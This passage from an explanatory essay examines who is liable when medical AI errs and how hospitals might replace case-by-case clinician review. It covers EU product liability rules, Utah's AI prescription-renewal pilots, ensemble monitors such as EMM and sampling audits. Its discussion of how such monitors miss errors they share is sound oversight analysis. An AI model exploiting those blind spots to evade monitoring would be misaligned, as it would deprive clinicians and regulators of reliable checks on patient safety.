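### Claiming against the manufacturer

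A patient can also claim compensation for a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), expressly counts software as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as Anumana is, the patient can also claim from its importer or authorised representative.

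The patient must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Damage includes death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to psychological health. A woman who developed an anxiety disorder because of an inflated breast cancer score might have a claim, but worry alone would not be enough.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed weak heart does not prove a defect, because the manufacturer never promised to find them all. The patient could point out that courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as the smoke alarm mentioned in the Directive's recitals (Council of the European Union text), failed to do so. But people expect a working smoke alarm to sound at nearly every fire, while Anumana's software missed about 15% of weak hearts in its published study. The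 patient would have a stronger case if the software missed far more than that in people like him and the manufacturer had not said so.

Several rules make such a case easier to prove. Once a patient has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. He might obtain the software's results for people of his age and sex, or complaints from other practices. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume the product is defective.

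A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. Once the AI Act's oversight requirement, Article 14, applies to medical devices, it could therefore help patients claim compensation. Suppose a manufacturer sold software in 2029 to practices where nobody could oversee it effectively. If Article 14 still applied, a patient who proved the breach would not have to prove separately that the product was defective. Patients could lose this advantage if medical devices were moved out of the AI Act's full requirements.

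If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the Directive also requires the court to presume a defect, or its causal link to the patient's harm, once the patient shows that it is likely. The recitals list machine learning as one source of complexity and state that a patient need not explain how the AI works, so the opacity that prevented his doctor from interpreting the result can help him in court. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

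Causation can be hard to prove even with good statistics. Suppose a faulty update lowers the software's sensitivity in older women from 84.5% to 65%, so that it misses 35 of every 100 weak hearts instead of 15 or 16. If the update caused new misses without preventing any old ones, it would account for about 56% of all misses. A woman whose weak heart the software missed could then argue that the fault was more likely than not responsible. If sensitivity fell only to 70%, the share would be 48%, just too low for that argument. Berz reports that English courts are reluctant to let such statistics replace direct proof. Under the Directive, courts presume a causal link if the product is defective and the harm is of a kind typical of that defect, which could help a woman in either situation.

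A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes this defence. The ECG software's manufacturer would find it hard to use this defence, because comparing the software's results with echocardiograms would reveal a fall in accuracy. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by software updates under its control.

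### Does an instruction to verify protect the manufacturer?

Suppose Anumana's European instructions told doctors to verify every result before acting on it. If a general practitioner without an ultrasound machine approved a wrong result and a patient was harmed, the manufacturer might argue that the doctor's failure to verify the result caused the harm.

The instruction would not protect a manufacturer whose software was otherwise defective, since according to the recitals, warnings cannot make such a product safe. A court must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which can include a user's lapse of concentration. A manufacturer that sells software to practices without heart imaging can easily foresee that doctors there will approve results they have not verified.

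The doctor's mistake would also not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. Under the Directive, a manufacturer whose defective product contributed to the harm remains fully liable even if a third party also contributed. The manufacturer cannot limit its liability to the patient by contract.

Instructions can still affect whether the software is defective, because courts consider how a manufacturer presents its product. "Do not use this result to cancel an echocardiogram" identifies a use the software is unsuitable for, and a practice can comply with it. If the practice cancels scans anyway, the manufacturer has a fair argument that its product was safe enough for its intended use. But a doctor without a scanner cannot follow the instruction "Verify this result." That instruction might even count against the manufacturer, because it encourages people to expect a check that nobody can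 make.

A patient suing the doctor for negligence could still present the same instruction as evidence that the doctor ignored the manufacturer's limits. National law may also let a manufacturer that has compensated the patient recover some of the money from the practice. A court should then ask whether the doctor could have obtained a scan. If she could have but did not, the instruction is good evidence against her. If no scan was available to her, the practice should explain why it used the software on those terms.

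### How far countries have adopted the Directive

EU countries must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reported on 3 November that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Another 12 countries had started, and the other 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. That count left Germany out of the finished group, although it had published its new Act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no published draft law as of 4 December.

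A delay matters to patients because they normally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until a country adopts the new rules, its courts must apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the Directive as far as they can.

National versions will also differ, even though the Directive largely forbids countries to offer more or less protection. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which makes the rule easier for patients to use. Germany lets courts order third parties to disclose evidence, so a patient suing a manufacturer there might obtain records from a software supplier or a market surveillance authority.

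The Directive does not bind Great Britain. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed treating software and AI as products under the UK's own strict liability rules. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027. Northern Ireland must adopt the EU rules under its post-Brexit arrangements, but had reported no significant progress by September.

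### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

The Product Liability Directive helps patients sue manufacturers, but not doctors or hospitals that merely use a product. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. According to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026), the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. Each country's law still governs fault-based claims.

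This was a loss for patients harmed by an AI system that acts without a clinician's approval. Suppose a hospital used the prostate software described by Shojaei and colleagues on a type of scanner the manufacturer had excluded, and the software wrongly gave a man the all-clear. The proposal could have helped him prove that the hospital's mistake caused the wrong result.

The proposal would have helped patients much less if their doctor had approved the output. Berz points out that it treated cases in which a clinician acts on AI advice as no harder than ordinary negligence claims. That assumption is reasonable only if the clinician can evaluate the advice. If the proposal had become law, hospitals might have had another reason to make clinicians sign off on outputs, because a human decision between the output and the harm could have kept the patient from using the new presumptions.

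Courts already have some legal ways to deal with missing evidence. Berz discusses a case in which the court viewed an employee's evidence more favourably because the employer had not taken required noise measurements. A court might do the same if a hospital failed to keep its AI records. A missed weak heart might not be discovered for years, so a practice would be wise to keep the tracing, the result, the software version and the doctor's reasons for much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for automatic logs.

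### Do clinicians become liability sinks?

The UK's commission on AI in healthcare warned that clinicians could become a "liability sink" for AI's mistakes. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, use the similar term "liability sponge". They imagine a clinic that buys software which outperforms its doctors. The clinic has the doctors only review the software's outputs and gives them more patients because reviewing is quick. The doctors soon accept whatever the software recommends. If a patient is then harmed, a court may assign a doctor more liability than her part in the decision deserves, which partly shields the manufacturer and the hospital that designed the workflow.

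Under negligence law, a blind validator is not liable for failing to detect an error that no reasonable doctor could have detected. But the patient's lawyer may still sue her first because her name is on the record, and the claim can last for years even if she wins. She may also settle to avoid the risk that a jury will misunderstand what she was able to check.

One reply is that the hospital will usually pay. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence, which protects a salaried doctor's savings but still requires a finding that she was negligent. Suing the hospital for its own negligence is often fairer, for example for using "not detected" results to cancel scans or for buying software without arranging the tests it requires. The patient then doesn't need to blame the doctor. This does little to protect a general practitioner who owns her practice, since she may have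 made those decisions herself.

A manufacturer could also give the practice an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses if the software is wrong. An indemnity that applies only if a doctor "verified the output" would not protect a practice whose doctors cannot do so. A useful one would depend on things the practice can control, such as using the software on suitable patients, installing updates and arranging scans for those it flags. Even then, it would protect the practice only to the extent that the manufacturer could pay.

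Insurance spreads the cost more widely, but a doctor should check that her policy covers decisions based on AI. An insurer that handles claims from many practices might notice a pattern of missed weak hearts that no single doctor could see, and charge more to practices that cancel scans because the AI reported "not detected". Insurers might also push doctors toward worse decisions. Tacconelli and colleagues note that beliefs about liability can influence care through insurers and hospital policies. An insurer that had read only the mock-jury studies, for example, might tell radiologists never to disagree with the AI.

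None of these arrangements guarantees compensation for the patient. Suppose the software misses a weak heart in a man without symptoms, and its error rate is no higher than published. His doctor was probably not negligent, and the software was probably not defective. If nobody is legally liable, neither the hospital nor the doctor's insurer will have to pay him. Berz suggests that no-fault compensation schemes might make sense in limited areas where it is not feasible to attribute harm to anyone. Such a scheme could pay him without a court having to find that the doctor who signed his result should have known it was wrong.

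## What can replace checking each case?

If a doctor's approval does not catch wrong outputs, the hospital needs another way to catch them. It can get a second signal about each output, check the software's results in bulk, or let the software act without a reviewer and put the effort into testing it instead. All three options still need people, but for tasks that people can do.

### A second signal from other models

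Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM) checks an AI product by running five other models on the same scan. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested it on software that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans. They trained five neural networks of different designs on 18,370 public scans to detect the same bleeding. Each network gives a separate yes or no, and EMM reports how many of the five agree with the product. EMM works without access to the product's inner workings, so a hospital could use it with closed commercial software.

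The researchers ran EMM on 2,919 scans alongside a product that the FDA had cleared.

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one model disagreed | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

A disputed output was about four times as likely to be wrong as a unanimous one. Disagreement therefore gives a blind validator evidence about the individual patient that she otherwise lacks. But overturning every disputed output would correct 454 errors and create 848 new ones, so someone still has to look at the scan.

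Fang and colleagues therefore chose stricter thresholds. They marked a "bleed" result as doubtful if no more than two of the five models agreed with it, and a "no bleed" result as doubtful only if none of the models agreed with it. Then they calculated how much accuracy would improve if a radiologist reviewed the doubtful cases, assuming the radiologist always gets them right.

With bleeds in 5% of scans, close to the 6.5% that the hospital recorded in its emergency units, the accuracy of "bleed" results rose by 38% relative to the product alone, and needless reviews were rare (0.14%). A wrong "no bleed" result is more dangerous because it misses a bleed, but the accuracy of these results rose by only 0.41%, with needless reviews at 1.4%. The product was already right about 98% of the time when it reported no bleed, so there were few errors to correct.

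The assumption of a perfect radiologist is generous, and a general practitioner looking at a normal-looking ECG could not come close to that accuracy. A second signal could still help her practice decide who gets a scan first. Suppose five more models checked the ECG software's flags, and the flags were right 50% of the time when all five agreed with them and 15% of the time otherwise. If the practice had too few scanning slots, it could give them to the patients whose flags all five models agreed with. The booking system could apply this rule because it requires no judgement from the practitioner.

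The main danger is that the models make the same mistakes. All five agreed with the product on 138 of its 592 errors. If each model had been wrong on a fifth of scans and their mistakes had been unrelated, we would expect fewer than one such case. Most of these scans showed very faint bleeds or things that look like blood, such as calcium deposits and tumours, which every model misread. Fang and colleagues warn that such unanimity could give clinicians false confidence. In those cases, a doctor would have been better off without the second signal.

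A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), reports that EMM also performed unevenly across gender, age and racial groups, probably in part because its training data underrepresented some of them. If the product's training data had the same gap, the monitor would be least useful for the patients who most needed it. Each new use also requires its own labelled scans, which a small hospital may not have.

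### Handing uncertain cases to a clinician

Some systems give a confidence score with each result. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* describes a Siemens Healthineers prototype that does this for brain bleeds. A manufacturer can set a threshold on such a score, so that the software acts on cases above it and passes the rest to a clinician. The prostate MRI software discussed earlier divides its work this way.

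Referring the AI's least certain cases to a clinician reduces errors only if she gets more of them right than the AI would. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, and 30 of them are in the 200 outputs it is least sure of. It refers those 200 to the clinician and acts on the other 800, which contain 20 errors. If she gets 90% of her cases right, she makes 20 errors and the total falls to 40. If she cannot check them and accepts the AI's provisional answers, the total stays at 50. If she guesses between yes and no, she makes about 100 errors and the total rises to about 120.

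When the ECG software's result is uncertain, the patient should therefore have an echocardiogram. A general practitioner asked to review these cases instead would still be a blind validator, unable to check the output, and the cases would be harder.

The best available figures on deferral come from Utah, where the company Doctronic's AI handles prescription renewal requests. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports on the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before renewing the other 9%. They thought 31% of the cases the AI had passed to a doctor did not need one.

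In 1,000 requests, the AI would rightly pass on about 193, needlessly pass on 87, and renew 65 that a doctor wanted to know more about. So it passed on about three-quarters of the requests that doctors thought needed attention. The state called the extra caution welcome in a new system, which seems right, since a needless referral takes a doctor a few minutes.

But the reviewing doctors judged each request from the information the AI had gathered, so they might not notice something it had failed to ask. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes a commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues, who found nothing in public materials showing that the system can access a patient's test results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. An AI's confidence has the same limit. If the system has no information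 that a patient's kidneys have begun to fail, it can assign high confidence to a wrong decision.

### Checking results in bulk

A hospital can also judge the software by its results across many patients, starting with a local test before use. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* shows why a local test matters with an example from Nicholson Price. An algorithm for finding pneumonia on X-rays had learned to recognise features of the hospital where its developers trained it. It performed well there and failed elsewhere.

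After that, someone has to keep comparing random samples of outputs with the right answers. The samples need to be larger than one might expect. Suppose an AI's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, and the hospital wants an alarm that would go off less than 5% of the time if the error rate had not changed.

| Cases audited | Expected errors at 5% | Expected errors at 10% | Alarm goes off at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing the doubling |
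|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 5 | 6 errors | 3.8% | 38% |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 10 errors | 2.8% | 55% |
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 16 errors | 4.4% | 86% |

A large hospital could audit 200 cases in a month, but a practice that audited ten a month would need 20 months. Frequent audits make false alarms more likely. A hospital that audited 200 cases every month would have about a 42% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The first alarm should therefore lead to a second, larger sample, and the hospital should decide in advance what result would make it switch the software off. Otherwise, people who already depend on the software will have to decide under pressure whether 17 errors are too many.

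An audit also depends on a reliable source of correct answers. With the ECG software, flagged patients who go on to have echocardiograms supply these at no extra cost, but checking "not detected" results would mean scanning patients who had no other reason for a scan. Only 1.6% of those results were wrong in Anumana's study, so an audit would need about 600 of these extra scans to have an 80% chance of detecting that the error rate had doubled. No single practice could do this, but the manufacturer could spread the scans over several hundred practices.

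Tracking what happens to patients later is cheaper but slower. A health service could count the people admitted with heart failure within a year of a "not detected" result. Some of them will have had healthy hearts at the time of the ECG, so a rise in the number would only be a reason to investigate.

EMM can give an early warning without the right answers for the scans. If its five models agreed with a product on 80% of scans last month and 65% this month, something has probably changed, perhaps the scanner or the mix of patients. The drop would not show whether any of the models had become worse, or which one.

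### Who does the monitoring?

Hospitals know that AI can deteriorate, but few seem to have made anyone responsible for noticing when it does. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on medical AI, mostly in the United States, including ten specialists in clinical information systems. Nearly all described how models go wrong over time, but none could point to a well-resourced, structured system for catching this, even at large academic hospitals.

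A chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier nobody monitored anything, and that the first improvement was to check each model at least once a year. Another participant had worked in an institution where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. The errors were discovered only because a researcher thought the data made no sense. The system may not have been AI, but clinicians received its results throughout that time and had no more reason to doubt them than the general practitioner has to doubt a flag.

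Owens and colleagues call this a responsibility vacuum, because several professions help introduce an AI tool and none is responsible for maintaining it. They also suggest that an institution can benefit from ignorance, since the law does not always hold it liable for harm it didn't know about. A hospital that audits its software creates a record of errors that a patient's lawyer could later use.

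The sample is small and the researchers found part of it through personal contacts, so it can't show how many hospitals lack proper monitoring. If anything, people who research medical AI probably work in places that monitor it better than most.

It would help to decide, before the software arrives, who will pay for the audit. In a policy brief, Fang and colleagues want policymakers to consider making vendor support for monitoring a condition of using the products. They suggest that a professional body such as the American College of Radiology could oversee the monitoring when it accredits imaging departments. This would suit a small practice that doesn't have enough patients or statisticians to do the monitoring itself, though it would still have to send in its echocardiogram results.

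### Devices that act without a reviewer

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the back of the eye for damage from diabetes. It was the first such system to give a result without a specialist's review. Staff in an ordinary clinic take the photographs, but most of them could not interpret one. If the FDA had required them to approve each result, most would have been blind validators, approving results they could not check.

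Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues tested the system on 819 patients at ten primary care sites. It detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. People still retake blurred photographs, refer patients with a positive result to an eye specialist, and bring the rest back for the next screening. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said that it accepts liability for the system's errors when clinics use it as instructed.

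Price told Michigan Law that a tool that works only if an ophthalmologist double-checks its answers has lost its value in places without one.

In Europe, a product from Oxipit reports normal chest X-rays by itself and removes them from the radiologists' list. It has the CE mark that devices need for sale in the EU and is in risk class IIb. A person still oversees it and regularly audits a sample of its outputs, according to Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop*.

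Louis Plesner and colleagues tested it in 2023 on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It would have cleared 130 of them. Specialists found an abnormality in ten of the 130, one of them critical. That is a higher share of wrong all-clears than readers might expect from "99% sensitivity", because most of these patients had abnormal X-rays. But radiologists had identified only 72% of the abnormal X-rays in their original reports. Clearing so few X-rays also limits the tool's usefulness, since it left more than 90% of them for radiologists to read.

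Hardian Health, a consultancy whose clients include Oxipit, thinks more manufacturers should follow this example. It argues that many of them use a vaguely described clinician to shift risk from their products to users, and that with enough evidence they could instead claim that clinicians may "rely" on an output without reviewing it. Hardian Health has a commercial interest in bolder claims, but a manufacturer that makes this claim has to support it with evidence about the software alone. That is a better test of an output nobody can check than a study that assumes a doctor will review it.

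### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah's renewal pilot began around the start of 2026 and goes further than screening, because the AI's decision can result in a patient receiving a drug. A patient pays $4, proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks a national database for a more recent prescription, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and then either sends a renewal to her pharmacy or passes the request to a doctor. The pilot covers about 190 drugs for long-term conditions. The AI may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

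The safety plan reduces human review in steps. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions are sent, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the first step as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which is much stricter.

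Even so, 250 cases cannot rule out rare dangers. An AI that made a dangerous renewal in 1.2% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all 250 without one. The monthly sample could be even smaller. Nonalgorithmic reports, from data obtained by Utah journalists, that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. At that rate, a 10% sample would contain fewer than seven renewals a month, and collecting the 200 cases in the table above would take at least two and a half years, which is longer than the one-year agreement.

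Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. Ten volunteer clinicians are now examining the company's figures on the state's behalf. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

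Liability is only partly settled. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and the agreement preserves injured patients' existing legal remedies. But Jaiswal and colleagues report that the company's terms of service cap damages, require individual arbitration and deny any physician–patient relationship. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not worked out liability for AI errors, mostly because no one has yet asked them to decide it.

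The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for physician oversight. Utah kept the pilot going but dropped two drugs from the list. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah can waive only its own rules, and federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

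Mello also warns of scope creep, and the pilots have multiplied. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) summarises three more that Utah announced on 5 October 2026. One, from Nolla Health, lets an AI write a patient's first prescription for any of eight acne creams and gels. Doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and those for the next 400 afterwards, once a week, then check at least 10% once a month. Nolla met the licensing board before it started, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

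According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the company's chief executive said that each Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it. Once the early review ends, that name indicates even less oversight than the general practitioner's signature, because she at least sees each result before approving it. The creams carry little risk, so the harm may be small. But a patient who reads the name will reasonably assume that the clinician made the decision, and it would be more honest to print "prescribed by software" with the name of whoever is responsible for the service.

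### Price's proposal

Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited roles, with training and support, while they remain in the loop. He does not want to remove them from all oversight at once. He told Michigan Law that explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from checking its accuracy. A hospital should state which job it expects the clinician to do and monitor how well the clinician and the AI perform together.

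For the ECG software, that would mean limiting the general practitioner to tasks she can do well, such as catching mix-ups and asking about symptoms.

In the longer term, Price wants regulators to evaluate AI as an independent tool that can work where medical expertise is scarce. The Regulatory Review explains that developers would test their systems with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts would spot-check random samples once the systems were in use. He sees this partly as a matter of fairness, because small and poorly funded hospitals can't run their own testing programmes and now rely on whichever clinician is present.

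His proposal depends on choosing the right comparison. Utah measures its AI largely by how often doctors agree with it. That makes sense for renewals, because a doctor with the patient's records can judge whether one is appropriate. The same measure would be useless for an AI that detects what doctors cannot see, because their approval is no evidence that its output was right. The ECG software's results would have to be checked against echocardiograms before it could operate independently.

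The proposal is also less clear about when a system should move from the first arrangement to the second. Utah sets numerical thresholds for this, but they are counts of cases reviewed. A better rule would also set a maximum error rate and require evidence that the true rate is below it. For example, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 renewals is dangerous, doctors would have to review about 3,000 renewals without finding a dangerous one.

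### Someone to answer to, and harm found late

One objection to removing the reviewer is that patients lose a person who is accountable to them. Jaiswal and colleagues write that when a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can identify a named clinician with a licence, a licensing board and an insurer. When the renewal is automated, responsibility is spread across the developer, a contracted doctor who reviewed some earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who clicked "accept".

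This is a serious complaint about Utah's contracts, but it doesn't show that someone must approve each case. A clinic could name a doctor who answers for the whole service, hears complaints and can suspend it. Utah requires Doctronic to tell patients how to complain to the state, and patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Utah could also have forbidden the cap on damages. The general practitioner who signs flags she cannot check gives her patient a named person to hold responsible, but she can't tell him why the software was wrong, and she may not be able to stop the practice using it.

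However, when an AI renews a prescription, the patient could also lose a visit at which a doctor might notice changes. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs Utah's licensing board, told the Associated Press that when he sees people after six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has changed. Doctronic replies in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Both are probably right about some doctors. The practical answer is to require a visit after a fixed number of automatic renewals, as the Utah agreement does.

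The other main objection is that an audit finds harm only after it has happened. Suppose software produces 2,000 results a month and its error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. A hospital that audits 200 of them at the end of the month will probably notice, but by then about 100 more patients than usual will have had a wrong result. A clinician who could check each output might have protected many of them, but a blind validator would have protected none, so replacing her with an audit would not leave these patients worse off.

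Large failures show up faster. If the error rate jumped to 30%, a sample of 50 would almost certainly set off the alarm, so a hospital could run a small check every week and a larger one every few months. The hospital can also let the software act alone only on decisions that someone can still correct. A 30-day renewal gives the patient and the pharmacist another chance to notice a problem within a month, and if the eye system wrongly clears a diabetic patient, he should have another photograph at the next screening. But if the practice cancels a breathless man's echocardiogram, he may have no next test, and an audit that later finds the error will come too late to help him.
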